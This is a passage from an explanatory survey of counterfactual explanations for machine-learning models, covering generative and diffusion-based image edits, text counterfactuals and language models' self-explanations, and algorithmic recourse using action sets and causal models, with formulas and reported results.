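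The search then changes the code instead of the pixels. It minimises

ℓ(f(g(z)), y′) + λ d(x, g(z))

over z, where z is the code, g(z) is the decoded image, f is the classifier (a model that assigns inputs to classes), and y′ is the desired output. The penalty ℓ grows as the classifier's answer moves away from y′, and d measures the distance from the original image x. Here λ sets the weight of the distance, whereas in Wachter and colleagues' formula it sets the weight of a miss. Altmeyer and colleagues applied a method of this kind, REVISE, to their 9. It produced a much more convincing 7 than the direct search did.

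Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues warn in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* that the search may still reach codes unlike any the decoder learned to handle, and so produce an unrealistic result. Cao and colleagues add that the gradients have to pass through both the classifier and the decoder and can shrink almost to zero, which leaves the search without a direction. They also note that the search usually stops just past the classifier's decision boundary, where an image classified as a 6 may lack the main features of a real 6.

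### Training a network to answer at once

All these methods start a new search for each person. A trained generator does most of the work in advance and then produces each counterfactual in a single pass. Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021), in *CounterNet*, trained one network to make the prediction and the counterfactual together. One part predicts the outcome. Another part receives a compressed version of the input, along with the predictor's internal representation of it, and outputs the alternative. Training minimises

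λ₁ · (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ₂ · (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − (1 − ŷ′ᵢ))² + λ₃ · (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

N is the number of training cases, and each sum runs over all of them. For case i, yᵢ is the true outcome (0 or 1), ŷᵢ is the predicted outcome (between 0 and 1), xᵢ is the input, x′ᵢ is the counterfactual, and ŷ′ᵢ is the prediction for that counterfactual. The three terms reward accuracy, validity and proximity, and λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set their weights. If the network gives an applicant 0.2, the middle term is zero when her counterfactual gets 0.8. This target is well past the usual threshold of 0.5, although the third term favours counterfactuals close to her original input.

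The first two terms tend to push the network's weights in opposite directions, so Guo and colleagues update the weights twice for each batch of data, once for accuracy and once for the other two goals. They compared the result with several other methods, including C-CHVAE, which makes random changes to an autoencoder's code until the decision changes. The table gives the percentage of counterfactuals that were valid and the average time for each one in milliseconds (ms).

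| Data set and prediction | Wachter and colleagues' search | C-CHVAE | CounterNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income) | 75.8%, 1,432 ms | 100%, 3.3 ms | 99.5%, 0.6 ms |
| HELOC (credit approval) | 100%, 1,340 ms | 100%, 2.7 ms | 98.8%, 0.4 ms |
| OULAD (dropping out of a course) | 100%, 1,706 ms | 100%, 4.8 ms | 99.5%, 0.8 ms |
| Student (passing an exam) | 80.3%, 1,929 ms | 100%, 5.1 ms | 98.7%, 1.0 ms |
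| Titanic (survival) | 91.0%, 2,146 ms | 100%, 6.2 ms | 100%, 1.4 ms |
| Breast Cancer (malignant tumour) | 100%, 986 ms | 61.5%, 434 ms | 100%, 0.3 ms |

CounterNet was more than 2,000 times as fast as the search on the Adult data, excluding CounterNet's training time. The search had trouble with the Adult, Student and Titanic data, where most features are categories, such as occupation. The comparison is not entirely equal, because CounterNet explained its own predictions while the other methods explained a separately trained network. For the same reason, a bank can't use CounterNet to explain a model it already has. CounterNet's predictions were about as accurate as the separate network's.

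None of the three terms rewards plausibility, and the proximity term does not produce sparse changes. On the HELOC data, CounterNet's counterfactuals changed an average of 22 of the 23 features, and the older search's changed almost 22.

Samoilescu and colleagues' generator needs only an existing model's predictions. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. One network, the actor, outputs a code, which a decoder turns into a counterfactual. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the model gives the desired output for that counterfactual and 0 otherwise. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward, which provides gradients for training the actor even if the model has none. The training also penalises large changes, as well as counterfactuals that the encoder would not map back to the same code. This last penalty helps keep the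 results realistic.

The actor also receives a list of permitted values. In one example, a 40-year-old sales worker with a high-school education could change only his age (up to 45), education, occupation and type of employer. The generator gave him a master's degree and a white-collar job, which changed the model's prediction to an income above $50,000. Across five kinds of model, the generator's average validity was between 98 and 99 per cent on four data sets and 87 per cent on the fifth, which has seven classes. It produced up to 1,000 counterfactuals within a few seconds. The autoencoder limited the quality of the results for photographs of faces.

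### Editing a photograph until the answer changes

Most recent methods for photographs use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To explain why a classifier labels a portrait "not smiling", the program adds enough noise to erase much of the detail but keep the overall structure. It then removes the noise in small steps, adjusting the image at each step to make the classifier more likely to label it "smiling". The diffusion model keeps the result looking like a photograph, and further penalties keep it close to the original.

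The classifier is usually trained on clean photographs, so its output for a noisy one is unreliable. DiME, an early method of this kind, therefore removed all the noise at every step before running the classifier, which is slow. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the clean image in a single calculation. That change alone cut the share of successful edits from 97.2 to 55.2 per cent. Stronger nudges raised it to 100 per cent but left visible flaws. They fixed these by allowing changes only where the classifier's gradients were largest, about 5 per cent of the pixels for a smile, plus a small margin. The full method changed the classifier's decision every time on one collection of celebrity faces and ran more than 30 times as fast as DiME.

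*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a related technique, flow matching, on compressed codes. A flow-matching model learns a velocity, the direction in which a noisy code should move to become the code of a realistic image. CLEAR starts from a mixture that is 60 per cent the photograph's code and 40 per cent noise, then takes 20 steps. At each step, it uses the velocity to estimate the finished image, runs the classifier on that image, and calculates which change to the code would make the desired answer more likely.

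The classifier's push may partly oppose the velocity. CLEAR splits the push into a part along the velocity and a part at right angles to it. It always keeps the part at right angles, and reduces the other part only when it points backwards. The fraction it removes is

β = −cos(u, v)/τ, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where u is the classifier's push, v is the velocity, and cos(u, v) is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Zeng and colleagues set τ (tau) to 0.5. At a cosine of −0.25, CLEAR therefore removes half of the opposing part, and at −0.5 or below it removes all of it.

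CLEAR also restricts where the image may change. A technique called Grad-CAM marks the regions that most support the desired answer, and CLEAR selects the largest connected patch. At the end, it copies the original pixels back outside that patch, since compression would otherwise alter the background slightly.

The edits changed the classifier's answer in 99.6 per cent of cases for smiling, 100 per cent for age, and at least 99.9 per cent for three pairs of animals, such as cougars and cheetahs. On the smile task, CLEAR ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58.1 times as fast as DiME. Zeng and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. CLEAR scored 2.18 on smiles. The score worsened to 4.47 when all of the opposing push was kept and to 3.66 when all of it was removed, which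 also lowered the success rate to 95.6 per cent.

The final picture can differ from the original only within one connected patch. If a classifier used both the mouth and the creases around the eyes to detect smiles, the explanation might show only one of them.

### Does the picture explain the classifier?

Altmeyer and colleagues object that a separate generator, rather than the classifier, then determines what a realistic 7 looks like. Suppose a classifier labels an image "7" if it contains the shape of a 7 or if one corner is slightly grey. No real digit image has the grey corner, so a good generator would never produce it. The explanation would show a 9 changing into a neat 7 and would not reveal the defect. The nearest-image search might reveal it immediately, even though the search's results look useless to a layperson.

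CLEAR's measurements show that the classifier often pushed against the generative model in all five tasks. These conflicts were more frequent towards the end, although the late ones were usually weaker. CLEAR kept between 83 and 89 per cent of the classifier's opposing push and removed only the part that ran directly against the generative model.

LeapFactual, a method by Cao and colleagues, deliberately tries to produce convincing members of the desired class even where the classifier's decision boundary differs from the true one. They report that such images can be useful as new training data. The images are more doubtful as explanations, because the difference between the two boundaries is the classifier's error, which someone checking the classifier would want to see.

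One defence is that the program can run the finished picture through the classifier, so the counterfactual statement is still true. This check rules out pictures that fail to change the answer, but it does not show which picture best represents the classifier, since the nearly unchanged 9 and the convincing 7 both passed it with high confidence.

Altmeyer and colleagues' solution, ECCCo, uses no generator and relies on what the classifier has learned. For each class, a classifier computes a raw score before turning the scores into probabilities. ECCCo treats the negative of this score as an energy, which is low for inputs that the classifier strongly associates with the class, and searches for a counterfactual with low energy. It also penalises inputs for which several labels remain credible. To test whether a counterfactual is faithful, Altmeyer and colleagues generate a set of low-energy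 images from the classifier and measure the counterfactual's average distance from them. If a classifier has learned a poor representation of the digit 7, the explanation will therefore be a strange-looking 7, which is less pleasant to look at but shows a developer something true about the classifier. The method needs the classifier's gradients, so an outsider who sees only predictions can't use it.

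Another approach is to change the classifier. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals during training and penalise the model when they differ from real members of the desired class. They also use the unfinished counterfactuals from each search to train the model to resist adversarial examples. This made counterfactuals up to 90 per cent less implausible by their measure and made the models more robust to adversarial examples. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, instead build the classifier into the generative model, so that a user can switch recognisable concepts on and off and see the image change.

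Both approaches reduce the conflict between realism and faithfulness, but only for someone who can train a new model. For a classifier already in use, a developer could compare the nearest counterfactual with a realistic one. If an invisible change to a 9 and a complete redrawing of it as a 7 both make the classifier answer 7, the classifier responds both to the redrawn shape and to something no person would call a 7.

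## Counterfactuals for text and from language models

A program searching for a counterfactual to a loan application can raise the income by a pound and see how the score changes. Text has no such small steps between words like "bad" and "great", so gradient search, which adjusts incomes and pixels a little at a time, does not carry over directly. Trying every edit is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 500,000 ways to replace one word in a ten-word sentence and more than 100 billion ways to replace two, and most of the results are not English.

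Distance also needs a new definition for text. Many researchers use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Others compare meanings by using an encoder to turn each text into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the two lists are. The choice matters because adding "not" is a single edit that reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning.

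### Four edits of one review

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task with a short review: "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a score and labels the review positive if the total is above 0. "Dull" scores −3, "failed" −2, "predictable" −1, "engage" +2 and every other word 0. The total is −4, so the label is negative.

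Replacing "dull" with "gripping", which scores +3, brings the total to +2 and changes the label. No valid edit could be smaller, but the review now describes a gripping film that failed to engage its audience. Also changing "failed" to "managed" makes the review coherent but increases the distance to 2.

The language model's edits in Kalyvas and colleagues' illustration are larger. In one version, the model first lists the words behind the negative label and then replaces three of them, so that the film is "engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience". In the other, it skips the list and writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", 7 edits away from an 11-word original. That version gets a positive label but reveals little about the classifier, because it removes everything negative and any one of the changes might have been enough to change the label.

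Two systems from 2021 make such edits automatically. MiCE, by Alexis Ross and colleagues, uses the classifier's gradients to find the most important words, blanks them out, and has a language model fill the gaps. Polyjuice, by Tongshuang Wu and colleagues, lets the user choose where to edit and what kind of edit to make. Both use a language model fine-tuned for the task.

### One model writes, another checks

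General-purpose language models can write fluent edits without extra training, but they have no information about the classifier they are supposed to explain. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods on a classifier built from BERT, an older and smaller language model. Established methods that use the classifier's internals to substitute words were good at changing its output. The newer language models wrote more natural text, but their edits often did not change the classifier's output.

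Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, tried two ways of supplying the missing information. One puts hints in the prompt. A feature-attribution method picks out the quarter of the words that matter most to the classifier, and the language model receives them along with the text. The other checks the results. The language model writes several candidates, the classifier labels each one, and the program keeps

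x′ = the candidate x̂ᵢ with the smallest d(x̂ᵢ, x) among those for which f(x̂ᵢ) = y′

where x is the original text, x̂ᵢ is the i-th candidate, d is the Levenshtein distance, f is the classifier and y′ is the desired label. If no candidate gets that label, the program returns the closest one anyway.

Nguyen and colleagues tested both of them on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. For each pair, the classifier has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The table gives the share of valid counterfactuals and the average number of edits when Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion weights, generated them.

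| Method | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 100%, 38.5 edits | 85%, 5.6 edits |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 93%, 46.2 edits | 45%, 5.3 edits |
| With hints | 94%, 45.4 edits | 40%, 4.4 edits |
| With checking | 99%, 34.6 edits | 84%, 3.7 edits |
| With both | 100%, 32.7 edits | 73%, 3.3 edits |

Most of the improvement came from checking the candidates. The program drew ten for each sentence pair. If each candidate had an independent 45 per cent chance of being valid, at least one would be valid for more than 99 per cent of pairs. The actual figure was 84 per cent, which suggests that the language model kept failing on the same difficult pairs. Hints made it change far more of the important words, but not always usefully. In one failure, Llama 2 changed "standing" to "stands" in "a young man standing outside a laundromat", and the label stayed the same.

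*iFlip* (2026) takes the checking further by prompting the language model with the classifier's new label and confidence, then requiring it to shrink the edit without changing that label.

Even a valid edit may not reflect what the classifier has learned. A language model can change a review's sentiment, and an accurate classifier will usually register the change, so the edit can succeed without any insight into that classifier. To test for this, Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on reviews with the labels swapped, so that it called most good reviews negative. They told the language models about the reversal, but Llama 3.1's share of valid counterfactuals still fell to 28 per cent with hints alone and to 76 per cent with checking. The language models were largely making edits that would change a person's judgement of the review.

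As with realistic image generators, the results may therefore fail to reveal the classifier's most unusual behaviour. If a classifier gives lower scores to reviews that mention a certain actor, a language model may never generate an edit that removes his name, and checking can only select from the edits it generates.

### When a model explains itself

A language model can also make the decision and write the counterfactual itself. Suppose it reads a description of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 and predicts a high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have to change for it to predict a low risk, and it replies that a pressure of 110 would be enough. To test this, someone opens a new conversation, submits the same description with 110 in place of 135, and checks whether the model now predicts a low risk. The new conversation matters because a model's earlier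 answer can bias the later one if it is still in the conversation, as Zahra Dehghanighobadi and colleagues showed.

Andreas Madsen and colleagues introduced this kind of test for counterfactuals in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the data. They concluded that such explanations could not generally be trusted.

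Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, added a test of whether the stated change is as small as possible. This is normally impossible to establish for text, because nobody can search every possible text. They therefore used tasks with only two to four features, written out as sentences, and ran each model on every combination. The models had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 (1,920 combinations of age and education), whether a house cost more than $1.5 million (1,600 houses), and whether a patient had heart disease (1,936 patients). From the results, they could map each model's decision boundary and find the nearest valid counterfactual for every case.

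The seven models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering. When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but they changed far more than necessary. Mayne and colleagues measured this excess as the distance from the original to the model's counterfactual minus the distance from the original to the nearest valid one. On their scale, 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, with an average excess of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make a house cost more than $1.5 million, o3 answered 46 per cent of the time with the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet.

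When asked for the smallest possible change, the models made the opposite mistake. Average validity on the income task fell from 97 to 36 per cent because most answers changed too little to cross the decision boundary. The valid answers were now close to the boundary. No model found the exact nearest counterfactual in more than a third of cases on any task.

Either mistake could mislead the doctor. If the model's prediction switches at 128, an answer of 110 is true but makes the target look much harder to reach than it is, while an answer of 133 is false because the prediction would not switch there.

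Mayne and colleagues found that random variation explained little of the failure. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3, 91 per cent of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under every wording. Poor arithmetic could not explain the failures of the best models either, since o3 always picked the closest of four cases when asked to compare distances. They also read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering. In these samples, the model calculated distances correctly but treated the decision as another program's and never considered what it would predict itself. Telling it to make that prediction raised the share of its counterfactuals that were valid on the house task only from 21 to 23 per cent. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in a separate conversation.

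Anyone who can run the model can get around this by using the model's own answer only as the start of a search. If the model predicts low risk at 110 and high risk at 135, repeatedly halving the gap, as MACE does with distances, will find a point where the prediction switches within a few queries.

Kalyvas and colleagues' results look more favourable. They tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. On film reviews, the smallest Llama changed its own label in 3 per cent of cases, the largest Llama in 82 per cent and the largest Qwen in 94 per cent. Across all their tests, each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in this rate. The larger models usually succeeded even though the instructions asked for minimal changes.

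The task probably explains the difference. A review has no hidden threshold to guess, and replacing "dull" with "engaging" usually moves it well past the decision boundary. Kalyvas and colleagues could measure how much of the original text remained, but they could not know whether a smaller edit would have worked.

They also found that an explanation can move closer to human reasoning while reflecting the model's behaviour less accurately. People had marked the passages that justified each text's label, so the researchers could calculate the share of a model's edits that fell within those passages. When the largest Qwen model first listed the important words, this share rose from 54 to 60 per cent on film reviews, but the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 94 to 83 per cent.

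### Predicting answers to altered questions

Most explanations from language models are ordinary prose and don't give an alternative input to test. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging these explanations by counterfactual simulatability, or whether a reader can use the explanation to predict the model's answers to altered questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If the model does say so, the explanation passes the test, even though it is false that all birds can fly.

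In one of their real cases, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Chen and colleagues measure how often such expectations are right:

precision = (1/|C|) Σ 1[h(x′) = f(x′)]

C is the set of altered questions for which the explanation implies an answer, |C| is its size, and the sum runs over every question x′ in C. The reader infers the answer h(x′), the model gives the answer f(x′), and 1[…] is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise.

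On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer or justified the answer afterwards. It had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how convincing people found an explanation. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more informative about the model.

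A precision of 80 per cent is hard to interpret alone, because a reader might have guessed most of the answers without any explanation. Later studies therefore have the reader predict twice. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor first makes a prediction from the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, then makes another after also seeing the explanation.

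Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the improvement into a score, the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error and the score is 0.3. A negative score means that the explanations made predictions worse.

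The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most tasks, the altered case was a real one that differed from the original in at most two features. Five other language models made the predictions. Every tested model's explanations helped on average, with scores between 0.11 and 0.37.

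This is compatible with the failures reported in 2025, because a model can correctly convey that age affects its prediction without being able to identify the age at which the prediction changes.

Part of the benefit does not come from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The score fell from 0.359 to 0.317 for the GPT-5 models and from 0.350 to 0.332 for the Gemma 3 models. The model's own explanation scored higher in all five families, which suggests that it has some access to information that models from other families lack, but the replacement explanations still scored about nine-tenths as high.

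Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

Human readers may gain less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The change in accuracy ranged from a 6-point gain to a 2-point loss, depending on how the researchers had altered the questions. The study was too small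 to establish whether effects on accuracy this small were real, but confidence rose far out of proportion to accuracy.

### What a test result says about truth

A failed prediction does not prove that an explanation was false. A complete list of a model's weights would be a true account of how it works, yet no reader could use it to predict the model's answers. Readers also fill gaps in an explanation with their own knowledge. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks and then answers that pigs cannot. The two statements are consistent if the model does not treat pigs as omnivores.

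Chance can also cause failures. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because the same model may answer the same question differently the next time. Mayne and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect by running two models repeatedly. A predictor that always chose the most likely answer would have scored 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for the largest Gemma 3 model. The actual scores were about 0.35, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

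Even when a model changes its decision on the exact input it named, which makes the counterfactual true of that run, the input may have come from common sense or from exaggerating every feature. Similarly, the reason given in a prose explanation can predict the model's answers without being the real one. Suppose a model refuses loans because of applicants' postcodes, but its explanation gives low income as the reason. If the poorer applicants in the test are the same ones who live in the refused postcodes, a reader who believes the explanation will predict every decision correctly. Only a case that separates income from postcode, such as a rich applicant from a refused postcode, would show that the stated reason is false.

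## Turning an alternative into advice a person can follow

A counterfactual can be true of a model and still be poor advice. In data on German bank customers, a model classed a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 as a bad risk. The nearest counterfactual was the same man applying for the same loan at 38. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use this case to argue that an explanation can show people what would need to be different without giving them a sensible way to get there.

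A search for counterfactuals may recommend an age of 38 to someone younger, who can only wait to reach it. It may also recommend a lower age, which is impossible, or ignore that changing one feature can change others.

Algorithmic recourse is the set of steps a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse, where the decision is treated as correct, from contestability, which starts from the suspicion that the decision is wrong.

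### Permitted actions and their costs

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search to changes that the person could make. The designer writes an action set, which lists the permitted changes to each feature. The list includes no changes to age. A person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and can go from five credit cards to three, but the number must stay whole. Some entries depend on value judgements. People can marry, but Ustun and colleagues think that a lender should not treat marriage as a step towards a loan.

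The task is then to

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

where x is the list of the person's feature values, a is the list of changes, A(x) is her action set, and f(x + a) = +1 means that the model approves the changed application. The cost stands for her effort.

The method works for linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. It uses an integer program, as Mohammadi and colleagues' exact search does. For each feature j that she can change, the designer lists the possible changes aⱼ₁, aⱼ₂ and so on, and calculates the cost cⱼₖ of each change aⱼₖ in advance. A switch vⱼₖ is 1 if the plan uses that change and 0 if it does not. Another switch, uⱼ, is 1 if feature j stays as it is. The program minimises the total cost

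Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼₖvⱼₖ

under three conditions:

uⱼ + Σₖ vⱼₖ = 1,  aⱼ = Σₖ aⱼₖvⱼₖ,  Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ ≥ −(w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the model's weight for feature j, and w₀ is a constant that includes the threshold. The first condition makes the program choose one entry per feature, which may be "no change". The second sets aⱼ to the chosen amount. The third requires the changes to make up the applicant's shortfall. The sum on the left covers the features she can change, and the sum on the right covers all features.

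The earlier applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 5. Her lender requires savings plus half of income to reach 25, so she is 5 points short. If her action set contains income rises of 5 or 10 and savings rises of 2 or 5, the larger rise in either feature is enough, and the program chooses the one with the lower cost. If her income could not change and she could save at most 3 more, no plan would make up the shortfall, and the solver would prove that she has no recourse. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the lowest-cost plan or prove that none existed.

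They measure cost by how far a change would move someone through the population. Let Qⱼ(z) be the share of people whose value for feature j is z or less. One of their cost functions is

cost = maxⱼ |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

so a cost of 0.25 means that the plan moves some feature by 25 percentiles and no cheaper plan exists. Among the five past applicants used earlier to calculate the median absolute deviation, two earned no more than 30 and three earned no more than 40. Earning 10 more would therefore move the refused applicant by 20 percentiles. Saving 5 more would move her by 40, so the program would recommend the higher income.

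For advice to individuals, Ustun and colleagues prefer a cost based on the share of people who are still ahead:

cost = Σⱼ |log[(1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ)) / (1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ))]|

Going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves the share of people who earn more, and the program counts it as more than six times as difficult as going from the 50th to the 55th. The program can also produce a list of different plans by solving the problem repeatedly, each time ruling out the combinations of features it has already used. For one person whom a credit model refused, the options included raising the latest payment from nothing to $790, or having a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one.

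### People whom a model will always refuse

Running the program for every refused person shows how many have any recourse. Ustun and colleagues did this with data on 30,000 credit card customers and nine versions of a model that differed in how strongly training favoured using few features. Accuracy hardly varied, but the versions with the fewest features left some people with no way to get approval. For those who had a way, the median difficulty score of the changes they needed to make rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The obstacle was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. A lender could replace it with one that recorded only recent defaults.

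Another test left everyone under 35 out of the training data. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66 under the resulting model and 0.14 under a model trained on all ages, although both models approved the same share of people overall. Ordinary accuracy figures would not show this kind of disadvantage.

An action set can still allow bad advice. In the test with young adults, every feature except age and number of dependants could change. The changes listed for a typical 28-year-old included increasing the number of payments 60 to 89 days overdue from zero to one. That change made the model's prediction more favourable, and the action set allowed it.

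The proof that no plan exists also holds only for linear models. For other models, one could approximate the decision boundary near the applicant with a straight line and search for a plan there. Ustun and colleagues note that this search may find a plan but cannot prove that none exists.

### When one change brings another

Ustun and colleagues' program adds up changes as if each feature changed independently. Karimi and colleagues object that acting on one feature can change others. Suppose a counterfactual recommends that farmers who want a better rice harvest move to a field at a higher altitude. If the air cools by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, the move also lowers the temperature, and the predicted harvest may not improve.

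Their solution uses a structural causal model, a set of equations saying how each variable depends on its causes. Suppose the applicant saves a fifth of any extra income. Two equations describe her finances:

income = U₁
savings = 0.2 × income + U₂

U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else that affects her income and her savings. The calculation has three steps. The first uses her present situation to find that U₁ is 30 and U₂ is 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −1. The second replaces the income equation with the income she plans to reach. The third recalculates her savings, keeping U₂ at −1.

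An income rise of r adds 0.5r to her score directly and 0.2r through her savings. She needs 5 more points, so 0.7r = 5 and r is about 7.1. Her income becomes 37.1, her savings become 6.4, and her score reaches 25. The plain counterfactual requires a rise of 10 because it holds her savings at 5.

In general, Karimi and colleagues

minimise cost(A; x) subject to f(x*) ≠ f(x), with x* = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

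where A is a set of actions, f(x) is the model's present decision and x* is the person's situation afterwards. F⁻¹ recovers the U values from her features, and F_A recalculates the features after the actions have replaced some of the equations. The actions must also be feasible and the result plausible. The cost counts only what she changes herself, so x* may be farther from her present situation than the nearest counterfactual and still take less effort to reach.

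The designer must decide whether an action adds to a feature's usual causes or replaces them. For example, a gift from relatives adds to the applicant's savings while she continues to save from her salary, but a heated greenhouse cancels the effect of altitude on temperature. Causal equations can also handle features that people can change only indirectly, such as a credit score, which responds to income and savings.

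For the 32-year-old German customer, the causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. It predicted that the smaller loan would shorten his repayment period from 24 to 22 months and that the model would then approve him. By Karimi and colleagues' measure, this took 42 per cent less effort than waiting six years. For 50 refused customers, advice from ordinary counterfactuals required on average 39 per cent more effort than causal advice under one type of model and 65 per cent more under another. Karimi and colleagues calculated these differences using causal equations that they estimated from the customers' data and assumed were correct, and no customer tried the advice.

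### Who knows the causes?

The causal advice depends on the assumption about savings, and the table shows what happens to the applicant if that assumption is wrong.

| Change in savings for each extra 1 of income | Income rise needed | Score after a rise of 7.1 | Score after a rise of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.2 | 7.1 | 25.0 | 27 |
| None | 10 | 23.6 | 25 |
| Falls by 0.2 | 16.7 | 22.1 | 23 |

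If she spends her whole pay rise, the causal advice fails but the plain counterfactual works. If the better-paid job is in a more expensive city and her savings shrink, both fail.

Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations don't need causal models, since they are true of the decision model whatever the causes are. This argument works for explanations meant to help someone understand or challenge a decision, but it is weaker for advice on what to change. As a partial remedy, Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating a change in income together with the career change it would require. Karimi and colleagues reply that advice without a causal model still makes a causal assumption, namely that features do not affect each other or that people can hold the rest fixed without effort. The middle row of the table shows this case.

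Karimi and colleagues admit that the true causal model is rarely known. A lender's files may show that applicants with higher incomes have larger savings, but this could be because they are older or have inherited money. The lender can't tell from the files what a particular applicant would do with a pay rise. She probably has a better idea than the lender, although she does not know the lender's formula.

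### Approval without improvement

Suppose the applicant borrows £5,000 from her brother, leaves it in her savings account until the lender has checked her application, and then pays it back. Her score reaches 25 and she gets the loan. She is no more likely to repay the loan than before. Savings predicted repayment among past applicants because they reflected spare income and careful habits, and borrowing from her brother changes neither.

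König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a change in the model's decision acceptance and a change in the outcome it predicts improvement. In their example, a hospital screens visitors with a model that predicts Covid infection partly from symptoms. Cough drops may get a visitor through the door, but they do not make him less infectious. A vaccination reduces the risk itself. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) writes the two effects of an action as separate equations:

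x′ = x + Gₓᵀa,  y′ = y + G_yᵀa

where a lists how much the person does of each action, x and y are her features and true outcome before it, and x′ and y′ are the same afterwards. Gₓ and G_y contain the effects of each action on the features and on the outcome, and ᵀ only rearranges the numbers so that they can be multiplied. For the brother's money, the entry for savings in Gₓ is positive and the entry in G_y is zero.

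Karimi and colleagues' method accounts for the effects of actions on features but still aims at the model's decision. König and colleagues instead look for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Yᵖᵒˢᵗ = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

Here do(a) means the person carries out action a, x is her situation beforehand, and Yᵖᵒˢᵗ = 1 means the true outcome is good after the action. γ (gamma) is the required probability, such as 0.95. The search can leave out every feature that does not influence the outcome.

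Improvement does not automatically lead to approval, because the model may fail to recognise it. If the model's average score after the action equals the probability of a good outcome, König and colleagues prove that the chance of approval is at least

(γ − t)/(1 − t)

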